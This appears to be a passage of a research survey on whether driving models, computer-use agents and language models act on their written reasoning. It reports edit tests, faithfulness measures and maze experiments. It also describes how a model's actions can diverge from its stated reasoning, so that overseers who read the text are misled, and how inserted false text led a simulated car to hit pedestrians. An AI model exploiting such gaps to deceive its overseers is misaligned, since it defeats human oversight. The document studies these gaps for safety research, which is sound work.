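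This scale allows rough comparisons between models, but it doesn't show how far a path should move if the model followed the new text. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its text changes from driving on to stopping. Over the 6.4 seconds that an Alpamayo path covers, the car would travel 64 metres if it drove on, but braking at 2 m/s² would stop it after 25 metres, moving the end of its path by 39 metres. On average, blanking the cameras moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by only 9.26 metres, and rewriting the decision moved it by 2.09. But if the new text calls for a nudge within a lane, following it fully might move the path by only a metre or two. An average over both kinds of scene cannot show how often the model carried out the new decision. The measure also ignores direction, so a path that moves away from the new instruction counts as much as one that follows it.

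### Missing text and changed meaning

The table gives each effect as a percentage of the model's own response to blanked cameras. The researchers used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, two collections of recorded driving.

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Rewriting | Negation | Swapping | Blanked cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.37 m |
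| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. AutoVLA responded somewhat to rewriting, but a model that followed its stated decision should also have responded to negation and swapping. The large response to deletion may be partly due to the input being unfamiliar. Edit tests on robots have the same problem.

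Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three changes of decision moved its path, but deleting the text had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently plan much as usual without the text, even though different text can change its plan. This helps to explain why Wagner and colleagues could hide its reasoning without lowering its score.

Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly only when its reasoning was rewritten, but it was more sensitive to deletion than its successor. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) found that, across its test conditions, Alpamayo-R1's planning error was 11.8% lower on average when the model wrote its reasoning than when its output was cut off after one token. This fits the model's greater sensitivity to deletion, and suggests that writing out its reasoning may have helped it at run time.

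Manalu and colleagues changed more of the text for some models than for others, so the comparison is less even than it looks in the table. For Alpamayo, the three decision edits covered the whole sentence. For AutoVLA, they covered only the part that justifies the action. For ORION, they changed the justification that follows the recommended action but left the recommendation in place, so they would not have affected a planner that read only the recommendation.

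Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, filled this gap by replacing all three of ORION's answers, including the recommendation. They ran the model in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. On an empty city street, text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and an instruction to stop made the planned path about 0.2 metres *longer* after three seconds. Text that ORION had written while braking on another occasion shortened the path by about 0.4 metres. Shuffling the words of that text barely changed the effect, and replacing them with repetitions of "depicts" roughly doubled it. ORION's path therefore depends on its text, but apparently on which tokens appear and how many there are, rather than on what the text means.

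The same researchers found that Alpamayo-1.5 changed its planned path in the direction the text implied. Text about a car blocking the lane shortened the path by 0.39 metres after two seconds, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These shifts added up when the model controlled the car. With the blocked-lane text inserted at every step, the car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with the model's own text. Alpamayo-R1 reacted much less, shortening its planned path by only 0.07 metres in response to the blocked-lane text.

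Comparing the two Alpamayo models can't isolate what made the later one more responsive to meaning. Manalu and colleagues describe the models as differing only in the reinforcement learning that the later one received, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, the later one also has a stronger base model and more training data. In a human evaluation, Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths but not its written reasoning.

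If a model's planned path follows its text, false text can cause a collision. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator and inserted text that said the road was clear and told it to accelerate. With its own text, the model stopped every time. With the inserted text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane, so the text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is weak. Alpamayo had learned from real camera images, so the simulator's images may have made it rely on text more than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

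### Agreement without dependence, and the reverse

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's unedited text matched its path. For scenes where the text specified a move to the left or right, they noted which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

| Model | Data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 scenes | 89.2% |
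| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 scenes | 45.8% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 scenes | 48.8% |

Neither Alpamayo result differs significantly from chance. ORION chose a side too rarely to be scored. AutoVLA's median endpoint on DriveLM was 7.06 metres further left when its text read "left" than when it read "right". For Alpamayo-1.5, the gap was one centimetre.

Agreement between a model's text and its path does not measure how much the path depends on the text. AutoVLA's text describes the direction it drives, but editing the text barely changes that direction. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text changes its direction somewhat, even though the text does not describe that direction. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. If that instruction names a turn, both the text and the path can take their direction from it, and they will agree even if neither influences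 the other.

Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason is one of several influences on the car's path, and the road, the obstacles and the car's recent motion usually matter more. Changing the reason can shift the path by half a metre without determining which side it ends on.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same separation for speed. ORION's stated intention to speed up, hold or slow down matched its action on 74–100% of the road they scored, even though shuffled words affected its path as much as coherent ones. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement fell to 13% when it was 10–20 metres from a stopped car. Much of this mismatch arose because the model braked early and kept writing that it should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl.

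The left–right test may similarly understate agreement, because many of Alpamayo's sentences describe small nudges. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examines a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin. Relative to its lane, the car did move 1.5 metres left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road bent right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the test would count this as a contradiction.

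Bends alone would not necessarily remove the gap between the median endpoints, because if they were equally common in both directions, cars that nudged left should still finish a little further left on average. But a car can also pass an obstacle and return to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds, and then its endpoint gives almost no information about the nudge. Alpamayo-1.5 committed to a side about twice as often as AutoVLA on the same data, probably because its rationales include small adjustments that AutoVLA's omit. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its scenes were real turns, which are easy to score from endpoints.

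Small nudges could therefore explain much of Alpamayo's low agreement. Manalu and colleagues did not measure positions relative to the lane, so we don't know how much. Their figures show that the stated side does not predict where the path ends, but they don't establish that Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite of what it wrote in all the other 84 scenes.

Human judgements of the whole manoeuvre give a higher figure. Yu and colleagues collected 150 sentences with their paths from Alpamayo-1.5, then discarded 50 because the sentences were inaccurate, unsafe or incoherent. Most of these cited something the cameras did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Among the remaining 100, the path matched the stated manoeuvre in 74. The sample also included manoeuvres such as stopping and following another car, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so this figure does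 not directly check the left–right result.

Paths that matched their sentence were also safer. Of these 74 paths, 2 were unsafe, compared with 7 of the 26 that did not match. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning, although most mismatched paths were harmless.

### Erasing the object from the image

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the cause a model gave in its text was real by erasing the object it named from the camera images. Their editing tool also removed shadows, reflections and glare, since a red glow from tail lights on the road could still reveal an erased car. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new rationale and planned a new path from the edited images.

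The new rationales consistently dropped the erased object, which is encouraging because it means the models' references to objects depend on what the cameras show. But the paths did not always follow the new rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original rationale was to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its rationale was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same.

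In that scene, the car's motion history may have determined the path, since neither the truck nor the new sentence seems to have done so. The researchers kept the recorded history when they edited the images, and if the driver had already begun to steer around the truck, the history would show it. The same shortcut let the models of Song and colleagues plan without cameras. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and do not say how common they were.

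Their test also lacks a comparison in which an irrelevant object disappears. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models changed their driving decisions about equally often whether a relevant or an irrelevant object was masked, while people changed theirs only when the relevant object was masked. When a model's path changes after an object disappears, the model may therefore be reacting to the edited image in general.

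Poor camera images can also change the text and the path together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj added noise, fog or extreme lighting to 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's outputs before and after. When the text changed, the path moved about five times as far as when the text stayed the same. A monitor could therefore treat changed text as a warning that the plan has become unreliable. But the model produces both the text and the path from the same degraded images, so the fact that they change together doesn't show that one caused the other.

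### One scene and a stronger verdict

Chembu and colleagues described the rationale in driving models as "functionally decorative" a month before Manalu and colleagues called the link between reasoning and action weak. Chembu's group based this description on an experiment with two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models.

The researchers gave all four models the same scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's rationale with five others: a warning that a pedestrian was approaching the crossing, a statement that the light had turned red and emergency braking was needed, and separate instructions to accelerate, turn left, and turn right. A model that used its rationale should have produced five clearly different paths. The researchers repeated the test with the camera images, the motion history,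 or both hidden.

When the models had the images, the five paths were nearly identical. OpenREAD's paths spread apart when the images were hidden, and spread further when its motion history was hidden too, so its rationale could influence the path once stronger evidence was gone. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together in every condition, and removing its rationale altogether did not change the path when the images and history were available. The two general-purpose models often produced meaningless paths without the images or the rationale, so their results are harder to interpret.

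Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo-1.5 never uses its rationale to plan, and that driving models in general produce their reasoning in parallel with the path. Manalu and colleagues make a weaker but better-supported claim. They tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 scenes with three random seeds and found that changing the decisions had 14.5–19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues found an effect in the direction indicated by the text, including on an empty street with a green light. Chembu and colleagues tested only one scene and judged the paths by eye, so they could easily have missed a shift of around half a metre on a plot of a path tens of metres long.

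That explanation works less well when both the images and the motion history were hidden, because an instruction to turn left should then have had little competing input. The replacement text may not have properly reached Alpamayo's action expert. Nguyen and colleagues had checked their own procedure by reinserting the model's original text, which reproduced its stored states and its path exactly. Their altered texts then changed the path. Without a similar check, a complete lack of response could come from the model or from the method.

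Chembu and colleagues' larger benchmark gives a second reason for their verdict. Across its 13 models, scores on 7,285 causal questions were also almost unrelated to ordinary planning error, with a correlation of about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA planned most accurately, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest on the questions, at 70.6%, and ranked fifth on planning. With only 13 models, though, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5.

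Even a reliable finding of zero correlation between question accuracy and planning error would be little evidence of whether a given model uses its own text. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet it had the fourth-lowest planning error. A model can be bad at answering questions about causes and still change its path when someone rewrites its stated reason, as Alpamayo-1.5 did.

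## Computer-use agents and rationales written after the action

The model that wrote DriveMind's rationales was given the path the human driver went on to take. Agents that operate computers and phones often learn from rationales written the same way, because most of their demonstrations are logs of clicks and keystrokes with no reasons attached. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Libra* that three common web and phone datasets used for training, MM-Mind2Web, GUIAct and AMEX, contain no reasoning, and that a fourth, AndroidControl, averages 11 tokens of reasoning per step.

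### From a screen recording to a training example

In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn such logs into demonstrations with written reasons. They recorded 22,625 tasks that people performed on their own computers. One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, so a program merged these into larger actions, such as a click at a given point or a typed string. This left an average of 18.6 steps per task. The program then paired each action with a screenshot from just before it.

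A screenshot taken at the moment of a click shows the pointer already on the correct button, so an agent could learn to click wherever it sees the pointer. To prevent this, the program uses a frame from before the mouse began to move.

When generating the reasons, however, Wang and colleagues deliberately showed the model writing them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what the person had done. The model received the code for the recorded action, a red marker where the person clicked, and an enlarged image of that spot. This helps it describe the right button, but it also means the model starts from the click and works backwards to a reason.

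### Thoughts that fit an action and thoughts that lead to it

*UI-TARS* describes an agent trained on two kinds of generated thoughts. For the first kind, a vision-language model received the task, the earlier steps, the current screen and the action the person took next at each step of a recording, and wrote a thought to go before that action. Its prompt encouraged reasoning such as dividing a task into parts, noticing when a part was finished, and reflecting on errors.

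Because such thoughts may fit the actions only superficially, the developers added a second method, called thought bootstrapping. An early version of the agent, which could not see the recorded action, wrote several thoughts and chose an action after each. The developers kept a thought only if the action that followed matched the recorded one. They argue that this forces the model to simulate a real decision.

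How well this works depends on whether the early agent acted on its thoughts. With a* for the recorded action, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the thoughts that pass the filter:

p(z | kept) ∝ π(z | o) · π(a* | z, o)

Suppose half of the agent's thoughts are sensible and half are muddled, and the filter keeps only thoughts followed by the recorded click. If sensible thoughts lead to that click 90% of the time and muddled ones 30%, then 75% of the kept thoughts are sensible. But if the agent ignores its thoughts and makes the recorded click 60% of the time regardless, the filter keeps 60% of each kind, and half of the kept thoughts are still muddled. The filter therefore improves the thoughts only to the extent that they already affect the agent's clicks.

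Even when the filter works, the reasons it keeps may not be the person's actual reasons, as with the similar filter in *Game-TARS*. The filter also keeps nothing for steps where the agent never produces the recorded action. Those are probably the hardest steps, where a good reason would be most useful. The paper does not compare agents trained on each kind of thought, so it offers an argument for bootstrapping but no measured gain.

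Yang and colleagues compromised by showing the recorded action to the model that writes the rationales, but letting it choose a different action if it could justify the change. A second model then predicted each action ten times, and they discarded steps where fewer than three predictions matched the recording. They also discarded clicks that fell outside the object named in the text. These filters reduced 170,000 steps to 81,000 and removed many labelling errors, but they may also have removed correct actions that the second model rarely predicted.

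### What the order of writing implies

Many reasons can fit the same action. *Recon* (2026), a study of how to model users' behaviour, gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, but only the second explains why the person didn't order water. A writer that sees only the situation and the order can't tell which reason, if either, the person had.

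The same problem arises with clicks. Someone might reopen a closed browser tab through the history menu because they have forgotten the keyboard shortcut. A model shown the click might write that the menu will list recent pages, which helps confirm the right one. This is a good reason to use the menu, but the person never considered it. An agent trained on thousands of such examples learns to write sensible reasons for its actions, whether or not anyone acted for those reasons.

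The agent's text can still influence its actions, because the agent writes before it acts, even if the text it was trained on was written after the actions. In the junction example, the camera alone was enough to predict every action. On a computer, several actions often work equally well, so there is reason to expect the agent's choice to depend more on its text. Wang and colleagues saw their agent reopen a tab with the shortcut in some runs and through the menu in others.

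Suppose demonstrators use each method half the time. If a policy chooses from the screen alone, its best option is to give each method a probability of ½, so the action part of its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, at every such step. That loss can fall to zero if the policy is also given the training text "open the history menu", because it can then predict the action with certainty. Imitation training therefore favors using the text wherever the screen leaves the choice open. Text written with the action in view is especially useful for this because it nearly always names the right action.

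However, this encourages the policy to use only the words that name the action. It can follow "open the history menu" and ignore the sentence that explains why, much as DeepThinkVLA used little besides the names of objects. The agent's action would then depend on its text, but its stated reason would have no effect. This argument is based only on the loss, and a trained agent might behave differently.

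### How much the text improves performance

Wang and colleagues trained their agents on three levels of text. Level 1 is a short description of the next action. Level 2 adds a thought before that description, and the thought may recall earlier steps, correct a mistake or plan ahead. Level 3 adds a description of the screen before the thought. The researchers tested the levels on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks.

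| Comparison | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levels in the training text | Level 2 only | 13.1% |
| | All three levels | 18.5% |
| Thoughts in the training text | Short | 11.5% |
| | Longer, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Level written at run time | Level 1 | 16.9% |
| | Level 2 | 18.5% |
| | Level 3 | 17.6% |

Training on all three levels instead of Level 2 alone added 5.4 points, or about 20 tasks. Wang and colleagues think the mixture helps because each level teaches a different connection, with Level 1 linking words most directly to the action.

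Writing a thought at run time made less difference. Level 2 beat Level 1 by 1.6 points, or about six tasks. That could easily be noise, since the same agent scored 16.9% in another test with slightly more random sampling. As with robot arms, much of the benefit seems to come from training. But the agent writes a description of its next action even at Level 1, so this comparison doesn't measure how it would perform without writing any text.

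Wang and colleagues report that the longer thoughts helped agents recover from errors. A model compared the screens before and after each recorded action and marked the person's mistakes. The agent did not train on the mistaken actions, but the next thought could describe the mistake and how to correct it.

An agent trained on the recorded actions alone succeeded on 4.4% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the full training recipe. The whole gap can't be attributed to the written reasons, because the full recipe also changed how the agent receives its history and added other kinds of data.

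The UI-TARS paper compared the same agent with and without thoughts at run time. On three benchmarks that resembled its training data, thoughts made the agent slightly worse when it had one attempt per step. The paper suggests that the agent sometimes reasoned about objects that were not on the screen. With 16 or 64 attempts per step, thoughts helped, apparently because different thoughts led to more varied actions. This hints that the actions depend on the text, since different thoughts would not lead to different actions if the agent ignored them when acting. Thoughts also clearly helped on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with no matching training data, even with one attempt.

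Long reasoning can also make clicks less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on their data with and without the reasoning, then tested how accurately it located objects on a screen. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell slightly after training without the reasoning and substantially after training with it. To counter this, they mixed in examples without reasoning and gave more weight in the loss to the action and its coordinates. Hu and Clune had given more weight to the text instead, but their agent never had to click on an exact point.

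Models that were not trained on these datasets show a similar mix of gains and losses. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning generally gave small gains or made results worse, and the models often failed tasks they could complete without it. Both models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

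### Right reasoning with a wrong action, and the reverse

Success rates don't show whether an agent's actions matched its written reasoning. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on phone agents. The researchers gave an evaluator model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, an agent's reasoning along with the screen and any history, and had it predict the action that the reasoning implied. They compared both this prediction and the agent's real action with the recorded human action.

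They call it an *execution gap* when the reasoning implies the recorded action but the agent does something else. In a *reasoning gap*, the agent takes the recorded action but its reasoning implies a different one. The table gives the share of all steps with an execution gap, then the share with a reasoning gap, on three phone datasets.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI (Chinese apps) | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
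| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5% / 9.4% | 2.3% / 8.1% | 8.7% / 3.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7% / 9.4% | 9.1% / 2.6% | 9.2% / 2.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5% / 10.6% | 10.4% / 2.4% | 9.2% / 2.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9% / 4.7% | 15.3% / 2.1% | 5.5% / 5.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3% / 5.1% | 21.8% / 2.9% | 12.3% / 4.7% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2% / 5.8% | 18.3% / 2.6% | 10.4% / 6.2% |

Execution gaps were the more common mismatch in 14 of the 18 combinations. They were largest on the Chinese apps for agents that had not trained on those apps. These agents probably identified what to press but could not locate it on an unfamiliar screen. Execution gaps are the more dangerous mismatch for a supervisor who approves actions by reading the text, because the text does not show that the action is wrong.

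Dong and colleagues interpret reasoning gaps as a sign that the agent learned shortcuts to the action and ignored its reasoning, but some gaps are much smaller mismatches. In their own example, the agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner of a news app, then used the phone's system back command. The researchers scored the action as right because the recording contained the same command, and the reasoning as wrong, although it would hardly have misled a reader.

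The evaluator's errors are a bigger problem. It agreed with human judgements on 77–94% of the steps the researchers checked, depending on the agent and dataset. They had already dropped the steps where the human annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. In three of the nine agent-dataset combinations, the evaluator's error rate was higher than the two gaps combined. For AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, for example, the error rate was 23% and the gaps add up to 13%. Some of the reported mismatches are probably the evaluator's mistakes, and it may have missed other mismatches.

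The two gaps also leave out some disagreements between reasoning and action. If the reasoning implies one action, the agent takes another, and neither matches the recording, the step counts only as "both wrong". And because several actions may be valid, an action this study counts as wrong is sometimes a valid alternative to the recorded one.

The effect of model size is unclear. Dong and colleagues report that both the execution gap and the reasoning gap shrank on AndroidControl as UI-TARS grew from 2 to 7 to 72 billion parameters. But they also report an execution gap above 10% for the largest models and about 9.2% for the 7-billion-parameter versions, which is hard to reconcile with a decline. The larger GUI-Owl model had smaller gaps on the Chinese apps and larger ones on AITZ. On AndroidControl, it had a smaller execution gap but a larger reasoning gap.

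*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measure. It used fixed rules to check whether a phone agent's action matched its stated plan, regardless of whether either was correct. For an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the action matched the plan in 83.7% of the AndroidControl steps that the rules could judge.

### The missing edit test

Nobody seems to have published an edit test on a computer-use agent, so the evidence covers only performance and agreement, not whether these agents' actions depend on their reasons.

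Cai and colleagues come closest to an edit test, which would give one agent different texts. They instead gave two differently trained versions of an agent the same written reasoning, which called for tapping a "+" button in the Pinterest app. One version tapped the button and the other launched the app. The same text can therefore lead to different actions after different training.

Researchers have edited agents' thoughts in settings simpler than computer use. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, transplanting reasoning in a grid task usually changed the preferred action. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) used ALFWorld, a household game played entirely in text, where the agent had to choose the better of two actions. Removing the trained agent's rationale lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 80.8%. When researchers inserted a plausible rationale for the worse action, the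 trained agent chose that action 28% of the time, compared with 82% for the same model before training. A computer-use agent also sees a screenshot, which it could use to counter a wrong thought, so its dependence on text could be quite different.

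## Language models trained on wrong or unreadable reasoning

A program can check each step of a search algorithm because the steps follow fixed rules, whereas nobody can check whether a generated reason for a mouse click matches the reason the person had. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used these checkable steps to test whether a model benefits from the meaning of the reasoning it copies. They trained language models to imitate a maze-solving program, and gave some of the models reasoning from the wrong maze.

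### Checking a maze solver's steps

Each maze is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model has to write a path from the start to the goal. The demonstrator is A*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps an "open list" of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A* closes the chosen cell, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and continues until it closes the goal.

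The search algorithm writes a line whenever it adds or closes a cell. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the line for adding the cell at (1, 4) is "create 1 4 c1 c2", where c1 means the cell is one move from the start and c2 means it is at least two from the goal. The model learns to write these lines, which often run to thousands of tokens, followed by the path.

A checker then replays the model's lines and rejects the whole search if it finds a single mistake. For example, the lines might add a wall cell, close a cell that is not on the open list, or lead to a different path from the one the model goes on to write.

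Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls. The models have about 380 million parameters and start from random weights, so they have no earlier training on mazes or English.

### Right paths after invalid steps

The model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path through new mazes of that kind 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid search. The model trained on mazes with scattered walls found a correct path through that kind of maze 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths came after a valid search, so almost one in five of its correct answers came after an invalid search.

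The link between valid steps and correct answers weakened further on harder problems. Another model, trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes of limited difficulty, solved 67.8% of new mazes in the same difficulty range, and 87.9% of its correct paths came from valid steps. On the hardest mazes, which needed longer searches than any in training, it solved only 16.2%, and about half of those correct paths came after invalid steps.

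Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that neither valid steps nor a right answer reliably predicts the other. That seems right for unfamiliar mazes, but on familiar loop-free ones the two nearly always occurred together. A longer search also has more steps that could be invalid, so validity would probably fall with length even if the model relied on its steps just as much.

The models also made the opposite mistake, completing a search that broke no rules but then writing a different path from the one it had found. A phone agent that names one button and presses another makes a similar mistake. This happened in 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses across five kinds of maze, or about one in six of its valid searches.

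### Steps from the wrong maze

To test whether the meaning of the steps mattered, the researchers shuffled them among the training mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but came with the search for an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the resulting models found a correct path on four kinds of maze.

| Training mazes | Steps in the training text | Loop-free | Loop-free with long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
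|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | From unrelated mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Scattered walls | From unrelated mazes | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on unrelated steps never wrote a valid search for the maze they were solving. They still did about as well as the models trained on correct steps, and much better on caves and scattered walls. For the scattered-wall models, this advantage persisted when the researchers changed the random starting weights or reshuffled the steps.

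These models cannot have found their paths by following the written search, so they must have worked them out from the maze itself. Imitation training encourages this because unrelated steps contain no information about the correct path, so a model gains nothing by using what they describe. In this respect, the models resemble the car in the junction example that drives by its camera alone.

Yet the loop-free model without any steps scored only 10.0%, so even the useless search helped. Copying any search may teach a model which coordinates are neighbours, or the extra tokens may let it do more computation. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

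Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. As they swapped the steps for more of the training mazes, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. A model trained on a mixture can't predict whether the steps will be relevant.

The effect largely disappeared in Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model already trained on a great deal of text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the search steps written in English. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% when trained without steps, 99.3% with correct steps and 76.6% with unrelated ones. When it had trained on correct steps, all its correct paths on these mazes were preceded by valid steps. On caves, training without steps worked best, at 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct steps and 38.1% for unrelated ones.

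The model fine-tuned on paths alone did about as well as the one trained on unrelated steps, or better, on nearly every kind of maze, so there is little sign that the unrelated steps helped. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on unrelated steps far outperformed the original model, which solved almost none of the loop-free mazes. Most robot and computer-use agents also start from pretrained models, so this smaller experiment is at least as relevant to them as the main one.

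### The most useful style was the hardest to read

Reasoning can also be correct but hard for people to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four styles of reasoning on questions about dates. Each question lists facts about a person's career and asks, for example, which other employer the person had while working at a certain university.

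The first style was the long, hesitant reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned this reasoning into the second and third styles, which were summaries and explanations written after the fact. Fixed rules produced the fourth style, which had two sentences, one naming the relation between the dates and one quoting the relevant fact.

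The researchers fine-tuned four language models on each style. They also recruited 100 people online, showed each person five examples of one style, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5.

| Style of reasoning | Accuracy after training | "I could follow each step" | Helped the reader understand the model's conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Highest for three of four models | 3.46 | 3.31 | 4.65 |
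| Summary | In between | 4.54 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation afterwards | In between | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Two sentences from rules | Lowest | 4.84 | 4.86 | 2.31 |

The style that improved performance most was therefore the one people found least clear, while the style they found clearest improved it least. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports that the difference in ratings between these two styles was statistically significant on every measure.

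This doesn't show that clarity itself makes reasoning less useful for training. R1's reasoning is much longer and considers most of the facts in turn, which gives a model more to learn from but takes people longer to read. The questions were also easy enough for anyone to answer by comparing a few dates, and readers might prefer the longer reasoning for a difficult proof.

The ratings also measure only how plausible the reasoning is, since even the "faithfulness" questions were about whether it had gaps and whether it fitted the listed facts.

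Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on two-sentence reasoning that named the wrong relation and the wrong fact but ended in the right answer. Training on correct reasoning gave higher accuracy in four of seven comparisons, and training on wrong reasoning did in the other three, across three sets of questions and up to three models. On the questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on wrong reasoning and 52.9% after training on correct reasoning. The larger Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% after wrong reasoning and 82.0% after correct reasoning.

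However, models trained on answers alone beat those trained on correct reasoning in five of the seven comparisons. Reasoning gave little benefit on these tasks, so its correctness could hardly matter much. The results are better evidence that a model can learn right answers alongside incorrect reasoning than that incorrect reasoning is as useful as correct reasoning.

### Cutting reasoning short and adding mistakes

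These training experiments show which text helps a model learn, but not whether a trained model uses the text it writes. Many of the tests for that go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer, to see when the answer stopped changing. It also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

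In one example, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the listed answers, and chose 4.67%.

The results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

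Reasoning could also influence answers with little or no gain in accuracy. Answers depended on the reasoning text more for a set of logic questions than for any other set except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only about one point. On a sentence-completion test, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, even though the model relied on it more than it did on several tests where reasoning helped.

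Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no benefit, as with the meaningless thinking tokens in robots. Rewording the reasoning did little harm. The benefit for this pretrained model therefore seemed to come from the content of the text, not its length or exact wording, whereas in the mazes even unrelated steps helped.

### When a model needs the text

There is still a good argument that text must carry part of the computation when a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing.

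Lanham and colleagues tested how much written reasoning affects a model's answers as model size and task difficulty vary. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. In sums with 2 to 16 numbers, it also made more difference on the harder problems. A stronger model can often answer without written reasoning, so a task that once required it may stop requiring it as models improve.

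The argument shows that the model uses the text, but not that it uses the text as a person would. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes this distinction, treating reasoning tokens as a store that carries results from one step of computation to the next. Their role need not match their meaning in English. In the extreme case of the mazes, the small loop-free model did far better with a written search, even when the search described a different maze.

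### Rewarding only the right answer

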